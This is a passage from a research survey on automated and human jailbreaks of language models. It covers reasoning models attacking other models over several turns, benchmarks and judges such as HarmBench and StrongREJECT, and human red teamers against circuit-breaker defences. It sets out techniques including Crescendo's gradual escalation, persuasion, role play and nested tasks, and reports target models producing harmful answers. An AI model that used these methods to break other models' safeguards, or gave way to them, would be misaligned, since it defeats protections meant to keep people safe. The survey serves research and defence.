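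The trained attacker's prompts also worked on 79.5% of requests to Llama 3, 66.5% to GPT-4 and 33.0% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Llama 3 figure includes harmful answers that a safety classifier removed at the end, which Ntais counted because a user could have copied the text as it appeared. The paper gives two accounts of the judging. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses and experts checked them, while in the other, people judged first and used Claude for the unclear cases.

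### Reasoning models that plan their own attacks

PAIR needed a loop built around the attacking model. By 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem in a hidden scratchpad before they answer, could run a whole attack from one set of instructions. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tested four of them as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B.

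Each attacker received one of 70 harmful objectives in its system prompt, along with advice on holding a long conversation, handling refusals and persuading the target. It then talked to each of nine target models for ten turns, with no human help. The targets saw the whole conversation, unlike PAIR's, so the attacker could build trust and approach the subject gradually, as earlier multi-turn attacks had done. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every response from 0 to 5, although the last two were also targets. A score of 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

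The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 objectives got a 5 at least once from any target, with any attacker. Each objective had 36 pairs of models and ten turns per pair, or 360 chances. No single attacker did that well. Counting a success on any of the nine targets, the results were:

| Attacker | Objectives achieved, of 70 | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90.0 |
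| Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.9 |

The targets differed even more. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer on 63 objectives, GPT-4o on 43, o4-mini on 24 and Llama 3.1 70B on 23. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant, did so on only two (2.86%), although four attackers had ten turns each. The 97% figure alone could easily mislead readers into thinking that every model tested was nearly defenceless.

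The share of all responses that scored 5 ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. Those figures understate the danger of a whole conversation, because many turns were small talk or preparation. Hagendorff and colleagues could not check whether all the harmful answers were accurate, but their own ratings of 100 responses agreed closely with the models' average scores.

The conversations clearly mattered. When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, gave top-scoring answers to only three. They also tried DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker, and only four of 900 responses got the top score of 5. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, but one non-reasoning attacker is weak evidence for that. Reasoning is also not enough, since Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, often revealed its plan to the target or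 dropped its role and began to argue for safety.

The other three attackers behaved differently once they had succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified the answer as harmful and withdrew, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop, and Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models becomes better at breaking the safety training of others. Their experiment did not compare successive generations of attackers, and Claude 4 Sonnet shows that a target can resist this kind of attack. A simple defence also helped some of the weaker targets. When the researchers added a line to each message reminding the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful, DeepSeek-R1 got only five top-scoring answers from 900 prompts. They did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless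 requests.

### How much the programs owe to people

GPTFuzzer and the genetic AutoDAN reuse jailbreaks that people wrote. PAIR starts from the request alone, but it also draws on human ideas, because its instructions suggest approaches and include examples. Its role-play instructions produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna, and role play was also the most common technique in the forum collections. When Chao and colleagues removed the examples, the success rate fell from 93% to 76% in that test, and the prompts seemed more direct and less creative.

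The 76% does not show what a model could invent without help. Mixtral came out a year after DAN, and its training data probably included many jailbreaks and discussions of them. It would have kept that knowledge even if the examples were removed from its instructions.

The reasoning models carried out their attacks autonomously, but they too relied on human advice. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, attackers used flattery or rapport in 85% of their messages, an educational or research purpose in 69% and a hypothetical situation in 66%. The researchers observed that most of these strategies were in the system prompt and that the models added little of their own. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem able to succeed. However, the full instructions, which the team refined through extensive testing, also covered refusals and long conversations, so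 the list of strategies may not have been the decisive part.

Ntais's results seem to support the same view, with 81% for an attacker trained on handwritten examples and 12% for an untrained one, but the two attackers were different models. The untrained one was Llama 3 8B, which Ntais could not turn into an attacker even by fine-tuning because its safety training was too strong. Some of the gap is probably due to its refusals to write jailbreaks.

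A resemblance between human and automated attacks does not prove that one copied the other. Novices who had seen no examples came up with disguises already common on forums, and GCG, which works by swapping tokens, arrived at an instruction to begin with "Sure". Some methods may be easy to find because they work on many models.

Gopher is a better test than Mixtral of whether a model can invent attacks, because it wrote its questions before DAN existed. It came to ask about invisibility without being told to, because questions on that theme earned more reward. However, its target had no refusal training to overcome, and human knowledge still entered through the scoring, because the judge that supplied the reward was trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

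More recent "investigator agents" use reinforcement learning to attack models that do refuse. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), these agents discovered readable strategies such as repetition and placing a summary before the request. Agents with only a billion parameters succeeded against much larger models. Investigator agents are the strongest evidence in this section that a program can find a working strategy from feedback alone, although the strategies are simple enough that a person could have thought of them.

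## Benchmarks that run many attacks side by side

Before 2024, researchers who invented an attack usually tested it on requests they had chosen themselves and scored the results with their own judge. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in ten papers, and few of those papers had compared the same methods. Researchers cut off the target's answers after a set number of tokens, and with a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, the choice of cut-off could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

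Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, gave researchers a shared set of requests, target models and judges. The team that built JailbreakBench included inventors of PAIR and of the attack that combines a handwritten template with random search. HarmBench ran 18 methods, including a set of human-written jailbreaks, on 33 models.

### HarmBench's human-written baseline

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 400 of which use only text. Some resemble those in AdvBench, some ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with a passage of context that makes them more specific. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to samples of 20 requests, and found them for half of the AdvBench sample but for none of the sampled HarmBench requests with context. A model that answers requests with such context therefore gives an attacker something a search engine would not.

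Each target model gives its most likely answer, up to 512 tokens long, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model judges most of the answers. The judge counts an attack as successful if the answer is a clear attempt to do what the request asked, even if it contains, for example, faulty code. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure a model's safeguards separately from its ability.

For the human baseline, they pasted each request into a fixed set of DAN-like prompts from the collection of Shen and colleagues. Averaged over every model tested, these prompts succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% for PAIR, 45.2% for TAP and 54.3% for GCG. But GCG needs a model's weights, so its average covers only 19 open models, while the others cover 29 models, including eight closed ones. The table below recalculates the averages from HarmBench's results so that each column covers one set of models,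 in per cent:

| Method | 19 open models | 8 closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.3 | 20.1 (suffixes from open models) |
| TAP | 51.2 | 27.1 |
| PAIR | 45.7 | 25.9 |
| Human-written prompts | 34.0 | 7.0 |
| Plain request | about 29 | about 14 |

On the open models, GCG's lead over TAP shrank from nine points to three. On the closed models, GCG's suffixes did worse than the prompts from both programs that write readable text.

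The human-written prompts did worst of the four attacks in both groups, and on the closed models they did worse than plain requests. The clearest case is the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which complied with 33.0% of plain requests but only 2.8% of those inside a human-written prompt. Shen and colleagues had seen the same reaction to known jailbreaks in that version.

This baseline is weak evidence of what a person could do. The prompts were public, people had probably written most of them for ChatGPT, and nobody revised them for the models HarmBench tested, whereas PAIR and TAP could revise theirs after every refusal. The human score is also an average over the whole set of prompts, while an attacker would try several and keep the best. PAIR and TAP had a handicap too, because the HarmBench team saved money by running them with the open model Mixtral instead of the closed models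 they originally relied on.

No attack was best on every model. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly ran GCG against R2D2 while training it. GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time on Zephyr, a comparable model without this training, but only 5.5% of the time on R2D2. PAIR's success rate fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. Testing with GCG alone would have made R2D2 look extremely robust. Andriushchenko and colleagues later broke it with a handwritten example.

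*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks by category. It shares several authors with *Do Anything Now*. Its human-based category consisted of AIM and two "developer mode" prompts, the three prompts with the most votes on a sharing site. Its obfuscation category included Base64 and translation into Zulu. According to *From static to adaptive* (2025), the comparison found that simple obfuscation can work in specific cases, but that attacks that refine a prompt over many attempts generally succeed more often.

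*A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) instead found template-based attacks the most effective. This need not contradict HarmBench, because researchers use "template" both for fixed prompts copied from forums and for variants that programs such as GPTFuzzer make from them.

### How judges err

GCG's original judge counted a response as a successful jailbreak if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A response can also avoid those phrases because it is off topic, incoherent or empty. When Mazeika and colleagues gave the judge random harmless paragraphs, it counted about 72% of them as successes.

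Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, noticed the problem when they tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 and quoted the beginning of a response that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. The full responses that Souly and colleagues got were mostly vague or incoherent and contained no usable information on explosives.

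They built a benchmark of 313 requests with answers that a person could check, and a judge that scores how useful a response is. A language model decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An empty answer therefore scores 0, the same as a refusal.

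To test this judge against others, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak and took the median rating as the truth. They measured each judge's bias, which is its average score minus the human one on a scale from 0 to 1. They also checked whether each judge ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as people did, using Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between an item's positions in two rankings of n items, and there are no ties, the correlation is

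ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For four of the judges, the results were:

| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Prompt from the PAIR paper | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring prompt | +0.01 | 0.85 |

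Phrase matching's scores correlated negatively with people's, so the attacks it ranked highest tended to be among those that people found least useful. If it had exaggerated every attack by the same amount, its ranking would still have been correct. The correlations come from responses by one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a judge this poor could make a ranking of attacks misleading.

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse. The two effects are hard to separate on a safety-trained model, so they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, so any drop in its scores had to come from reduced ability. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores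 on 171 harmless exam questions. A model that has to decode a request or answer in a strange format has more ways to get the answer wrong.

Many published jailbreaks were much weaker than their papers had reported, but some remained effective under the stricter judge. PAIR and the persuasion attack of Zeng and colleagues were the most effective of the 37. The models were still not safe, because an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B.

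### Thirteen attacks on ten models

In the largest recent comparison, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using HarmBench's requests.

- ReNeLLM (66.60%) has a language model reword the request and nest it inside a harmless-looking task, such as completing some code.
- ActorBreaker (61.35%) works towards the request over several turns of conversation.
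- LLM-Adaptive (57.65%) is the paper's name for the handwritten template and random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

Results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. The second column of figures below, calculated from the paper's results, covers only the four most resistant models (o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max). The last column gives the average number of tokens used per attack on Llama 3 8B.

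| Attack | Ten models, % | Four most resistant, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6 | 43.8 | 5,700 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4 | 46.6 | 82,000 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7 | 1.3 | 444,000 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6 | 42.6 | 900 |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2 | 22.4 | 16,000 |
| PAIR | 50.2 | 33.1 | 74,000 |
| Persuasion | 48.6 | 30.0 | 14,000 |
| Best-of-N | 18.1 | 9.6 | 29,000 |

LLM-Adaptive ranks third of the 13 attacks on average across all ten models, but last on the four resistant ones. It worked on more than 90% of requests to six models and on 5% or less to the other four, so its average is far from its success rate on any single model. CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed programming format, did almost as well as ReNeLLM on the resistant models and used the fewest tokens of any attack.

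Xu and colleagues measure this unevenness with a concentration index borrowed from economics, where it shows whether a few firms dominate a market. If αᵢ is an attack's success rate on model i, the index is

Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)².

An attack that works equally well on all ten models scores 0.10, and one that works on only one model scores 1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of models the attack would cover if it worked equally well on each. ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker both scored 0.11, equivalent to about nine models, and LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, equivalent to about six.

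Adding a filter changes the ranking of attacks again. With Llama Guard added to Mistral 7B, LLM-Adaptive lost 99% of its successes, but ActorBreaker lost only 21%. One likely reason is that ActorBreaker works gradually over a conversation, and each turn looks fairly innocent.

Best-of-N Jailbreaking reported a 78% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with up to 10,000 versions of each request. In this comparison, the method worked on only 4.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model may be more robust, but 29,000 tokens per attack also allowed far fewer than 10,000 attempts.

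Xu and colleagues conclude that human-designed strategies and long conversations are the most effective. Most of the leading attacks combine human and automated work, so the results don't show that people outperform programs. People devised the disguises in ReNeLLM and the persuasion attack, and language models apply them to each request. The researchers discuss GCG and DAN but ran neither, so their comparison of 13 attacks includes no pure gradient search and no prompt copied from a forum.

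The newest models in the test date from 2025, and HarmBench's requests had been public since early 2024, so developers could have trained newer models to refuse them. Xu and colleagues ran two further experiments to check this and concluded that exposure to the requests could not explain all of the newer models' resistance.

### Which attacks transferred

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues wrote jailbreaks for four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them unchanged on three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The transfer rate is the share of all prompts that worked on the new model, whether or not they had worked on the source. LLM-Adaptive had the highest average rate, at 43.4%, followed by the persuasion attack (35.8%), ReNeLLM (32.3%) and ActorBreaker (30.6%). PAIR was sixth, at 28.4%. Best-of-N and CipherChat, which writes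 requests in cipher, both averaged about 4%.

The researchers think that persuasion and ReNeLLM transfer well between models because they divert the model to a task that looks legitimate. Every chat model learns to help with ordinary tasks such as writing code, so a disguise that relies on this helpfulness does not depend on one model's details. A random change to the spelling of a request, by contrast, may succeed only because of how one model responds to it. CipherChat needs a target that can read the cipher, and this ability varies between models.

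LLM-Adaptive's lead seems to contradict the poor transfer of adversarial suffixes. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the attack getting a model to open with a word such as "Sure", after which language models tend to continue in the same vein. The handwritten template may also account for much of the success, but the transfer test did not separate its effect from that of the suffix. The three new models were all fairly small and open, and the attack almost never worked on the four resistant models in the main test, so the 43% transfer rate does not predict how it would do on a well-defended model.

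The paper also divides each attack's success rate on the new model by its rate on the source model. PAIR's average ratio was 1.34, so its prompts tended to do better on models they were not written for. Some of the source models were harder to jailbreak than the new ones, so a prompt that failed on Claude could still work on a small open model. The ratio can mislead when the success rate on the source model is very low. DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, although only 11.4% of its prompts worked on the new models. In the main test, it had succeeded on just 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

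### An expert against random search

None of these benchmarks gave a person and a program the same materials. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) came closer. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three could carry a harmful request on their own, and the rest were additions such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

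A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled 500 by hand. Both had to spread their choices about evenly over the 23 main techniques. The team then tested the combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons, and about cyberattacks. A combination had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. If it also worked on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72, it counted as a universal jailbreak. The numbers that passed in at least one domain were:

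| Model | Random, of 1,000 | Expert, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The expert had half as many tries, so the success rate per combination was about 12 times as high on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as high on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the main text, the expert's versions raised the average success rate on every model, but a chart caption limits this claim to the susceptible ones.

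The expert knew which techniques tend to work and used them repeatedly, while the random search wasted many attempts on additions that had no effect or made things worse. Timm and colleagues used the random search results to estimate how much each technique helped, and the five that the expert favoured most all had a positive effect. A second round of automated search could have concentrated on those. Random search was also cheap, at an estimated $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro for an attacker with the team's tools.

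The expert and the random search succeeded most often on nearly the same combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations (five domains on each of the two susceptible models) by average success rate, once for the expert and once for the random search, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through a ranking of ten would give a correlation of 0.94. The researchers conclude that expertise made attacks stronger at weak points that random search had already found, but did not uncover a different kind of weakness.

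The correlation supports this only in part. The expert and the program drew on the same 67 techniques, so neither could find a weakness that needed a technique outside that set. If one model was weaker than the other in most domains, that alone would raise the correlation. The correlation also can't show whether the attacks succeeded for the same reason, because it only compares where they succeeded.

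The judge may also have contributed. It combined three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content. In a check against 600 human labels, it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to a third in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The same judge scored both sets of attacks, so its misses would lower both sets of scores in the same domains and make them look more alike. Timm and colleagues say that the errors do not affect comparisons between models, which seems fair, but comparisons between domains are less reliable.

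The judge did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Souly and colleagues had found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite a later paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu and three co-authors, 2026), which found that this effect disappears as models become more capable. If so, empty jailbreaks are a smaller problem on the leading models of 2026 than they were on GPT-4.

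The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply only to static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and every other method that revises a prompt after seeing the target's response, because such searches would have cost too much at this scale. The expert also had to work without feedback.

### How far published rates can be compared

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much a ranking depends on the way researchers measure success. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 AdvBench requests, and used three judges. One looked for refusal phrases, another was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was the language model Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The averages over the three models, in per cent, were:

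| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a rare language | 96 | 63 | 3 |
| PAIR | 91 | 46 | 21 |
| Repeated rewriting | 88 | 15 | 23 |
| GCG | 66 | 21 | 27 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66 | 0 | 37 |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 63 | 7 | 37 |
| Persuasion | 62 | 7 | 53 |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14 | 1 | 15 |

The translation attack ranks first with two of the judges and last with the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. PAIR scores 25 points higher than GCG with the first two judges and six points lower with the third.

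None of the three judges is consistently the strictest. DeepInception's success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37% under the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these responses, so they could not establish which judge was right in each case. The persuasion attack's first place also calls for some caution, because Qwen3 30B both wrote the attack's prompts and scored the results.

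Another ranking reversed when the number of attempts changed. On Vicuna, rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and DeepInception scored 32% with one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The researchers also cut rewriting from five separate starting points to one, so the number of responses was not the only change.

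Nguyen and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B the 50 requests with no jailbreak, 100 times each. With a single response per request, all three judges had given a success rate of 0%. With 100 responses, the rates were 100% by the refusal-phrase judge, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the researchers read the responses and, using an informal standard, put the rate at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues had seen a similar effect at a setting that makes answers unusually random, but this test used the default setting of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. An attack that gets 100 attempts per request is therefore effective only if it succeeds more often than sending the plain request 100 times.

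Published success rates for PAIR on Llama 2 7B vary widely. Its inventors reported 4% and HarmBench 9%, while Nguyen and colleagues got 8%, 60% or 88%, depending on the judge. With differences this large, readers cannot rank two attacks by comparing figures from different papers. A comparison within one benchmark is safer if the attacks had similar numbers of attempts and the judge's verdicts closely match human ones, but the ranking may still not hold for other models.

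Nguyen and colleagues used three small models and ran the full experiment only once, so they do not claim that the differences they found are statistically significant. Chance might explain a gap of a few points between PAIR and GCG, but it is very unlikely to explain translation's drop from 144 successes out of 150 to four, since the judges were scoring answers from the same attack.

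## Human testers against defences that had stopped automated attacks

By mid-2024, researchers had built several defences that cut the success rates of automated jailbreaks to nearly zero, but had tested them mainly with attacks that fit in a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to attack four of these defences in ordinary conversations. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, and included Riley Goodside, who had posted the early examples of GPT-3 abandoning its instructions.

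### Four defences built into the model

All four defences rely on further training of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

RR, short for representation rerouting and also known as circuit breakers, changes the activations that harmful text produces. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, describe the method. If h is the original model's activation for a piece of harmful text and h′ is the fine-tuned model's, training minimises

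max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles. Another loss keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. A model with this defence often breaks down into gibberish when it begins a harmful answer.

CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, also uses circuit breakers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. DERTA teaches the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start.

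Li and colleagues added no perplexity filters or safety classifiers, so their results apply to the models alone, not to a commercial service with several layers of safeguards.

### The testers and the programs

Most of the testers had already attacked at least three leading language models before those models were released. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees. At least six of them tested each defence.

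The human testers tried to get answers to 240 HarmBench requests through a chat window, without access to the model's weights or output probabilities. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. They could also choose between three settings for temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

If the first tester got only part of what the request asked for, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried. Up to three testers could therefore spend up to 90 minutes in total on a request. In a final check, GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had accepted, so the human success rates are probably slightly too low.

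For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, GPTFuzzer, the genetic AutoDAN and a simple method in which a language model writes prompts without feedback. Unlike the human testers, GCG and AutoPrompt could use the model's weights. GPT-4o screened the results of the automated attacks, and people reviewed everything it flagged.

### Results by defence

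The "any program" column counts a request as a success if at least one of the six programs got an answer. The success rates are in per cent:

| Defence | People | Any program | Best single program | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 (PAIR) | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 (PAIR) | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 (GCG) | 12.6 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 (earlier tests) | 0.0 (earlier tests) | 16.5 |

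Li and colleagues summarise this as people succeeding more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. In their own tests, only LAT matches both figures, and only if each automated attack is counted separately. People succeeded on barely half the requests to RR, and the six automated attacks together succeeded on more than two-thirds of those to DERTA. People still did better than all six combined against each of the three open defences, by 20 to 65 percentage points.

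The zeros for CYGNET come from the paper that introduced it. Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result, because the set-up may have differed. Gray Swan's chat site ends a conversation when the circuit breaker detects harmful content, but the testers' interface let them continue. The 70.4% includes only jailbreaks that worked before the breaker triggered. Including later ones would raise it to 77.5%.

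Human testers jailbroke CYGNET more often than RR, although automated attacks had succeeded less often against CYGNET. A low success rate for automated attacks was therefore a poor guide to how well a defence would resist people.

The testers' comments suggest that they learned each defence's weaknesses as they worked. One tester found a trick that worked so well on DERTA that they used it wherever possible. Another had relied on the same trick against CYGNET and found LAT almost immune to it. With six testers on a defence, each would have attempted about 40 requests and could have reused whatever had worked. PAIR, by contrast, does not reuse anything from other requests.

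Testers also complained that the defences made some of the models refuse harmless questions, and one tester would not have wanted to use any of them.

### A model trained to forget

Machine unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, so that even a successful jailbreak can't retrieve it. Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to the same Llama model and tested it on 43 biology questions whose answers could help someone make a weapon. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to get the answers within 30 minutes, so the team removed the time limit and let them choose their questions. The experiment ended after a total of 240 hours of work.

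People recovered about 11 more answers than the six programs combined, and about 17 more than the best single program. RMU had evidently left some of the knowledge in the model. The comparison between people and programs is less informative, because people had 240 hours, more than five and a half per question, while the programs kept their default limits. Even with the extra time, people did worse against RMU than against any of the four HarmBench defences.

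### The published conversations

The team released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. Each conversation comes with the tester's main tactic, the time taken and a comment on the approach. Li and colleagues say on the dataset's page that they removed the model's replies and any jailbreaks that might contain sensitive information. Researchers must apply for access and may not use the data commercially.

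Going by the human success rates, the testers produced 685 jailbreaks on HarmBench alone, so the release leaves out more than a fifth of them. It also contains no failed attempts, which limits its use for studying why some conversations succeed.

### Two differences at once

The programs sent each prompt in a new conversation, while people could build on the target's earlier replies. The study's comparison of people with programs was therefore also a comparison of conversations with single messages.

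Let H be the success rate of people and P that of programs, with a subscript 1 for single messages and m for conversations of many turns. Li and colleagues measured Hₘ and P₁. The gap between them is

Hₘ − P₁ = (Hₘ − Pₘ) + (Pₘ − P₁).

The gap is the sum of the advantage people have over programs in conversation (Hₘ − Pₘ) and the advantage a program gains from being able to converse (Pₘ − P₁). The study has no value for Pₘ, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from each.

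A fair comparison would also test people writing single messages and programs holding conversations, with the same defences, requests and judge. Each attacker would need a similar budget, measured in replies from the target or in money, and the same chance to apply lessons from earlier requests to later ones.

Li and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They suggested limiting people to a single message in future work, and wrote that their results did not establish that human red teaming was superior. About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but testers had no reason to limit themselves to one.

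### Crescendo

An automated multi-turn attack already existed, but its code was not yet public when Li and colleagues ran their tests. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), of Microsoft, introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with a harmless question on a related subject and approaches the forbidden request in small steps. Later messages refer to the model's own replies, so the attacker rarely has to name the goal. The researchers compared this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour is more likely to agree to a larger one.

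They tested the effect of each step with a mild example, a three-message conversation that gets Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance of success from the probability that the model's reply would begin with "Sure". After both earlier messages, the final request had a 99.9% chance of success. Without the opening message, this fell to 17.3%. When the final request named the word instead of referring back to it, the chance was below 1%, even after both earlier messages. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model's own text can lead it to accept a request it would otherwise refuse.

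The team first ran Crescendo by hand on ten tasks against seven models, with up to four attempts each. They succeeded in all but one of the 70 cases, although an output filter blocked the answer in two.

In the automated version, GPT-4 writes each message using examples of successful attacks, a summary of the conversation and a judge's score for the latest reply. If the target refuses, the program deletes the exchange from the target's history and tries another wording, up to ten times.

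Russinovich and colleagues ran this program ten times on each of 50 AdvBench requests. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro, compared with 40.0% and 33.0% for PAIR. Crescendo succeeded at least once in ten runs for 98% of requests against GPT-4 and 100% against Gemini Pro, compared with 76% and 80% for PAIR. GPT-4 wrote the attacks and judged them, though the researchers also checked the highest-scoring responses by hand.

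Gradual attacks are hard to stop by blocking individual messages. *D-Judge* (2026) tests defences against Crescendo, ActorBreaker and three other automated multi-turn attacks. It reports that the attacks still had a substantial success rate when individual turns were blocked after malicious intent was detected.

### The same words in one message

Conversation could help an attacker by spreading a request over several messages or by letting the attacker react to the replies. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of spreading on its own. They disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code and sent each one both as a single message and split over several. Across eight models, the single-message requests succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split requests 24.1%, by the researchers' own labelling.

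The difference between the two formats is small on average but larger on some models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only in pieces and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message, and none worked only in pieces. The Opus percentages may be based on as few as 12 successes. Still, a developer who tests only one format will miss some jailbreaks.

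Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, ran a similar test with the human conversations that Li and colleagues had published. They merged each tester's messages into a single prompt, without the model's replies, using three fixed formats. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Conversation | Single prompt, range of three formats | Best format for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
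| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2–85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2–88.6 | 95.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 86.8–88.8 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 59.2–63.1 | 70.6 |

The single prompts get three chances in the last column, so the range is the fairer comparison. On the range, a single prompt did better than the conversations on Mistral, worse on Llama and about as well on the other two. Once a person had found a conversation that worked, a single prompt could reproduce most of its effect.

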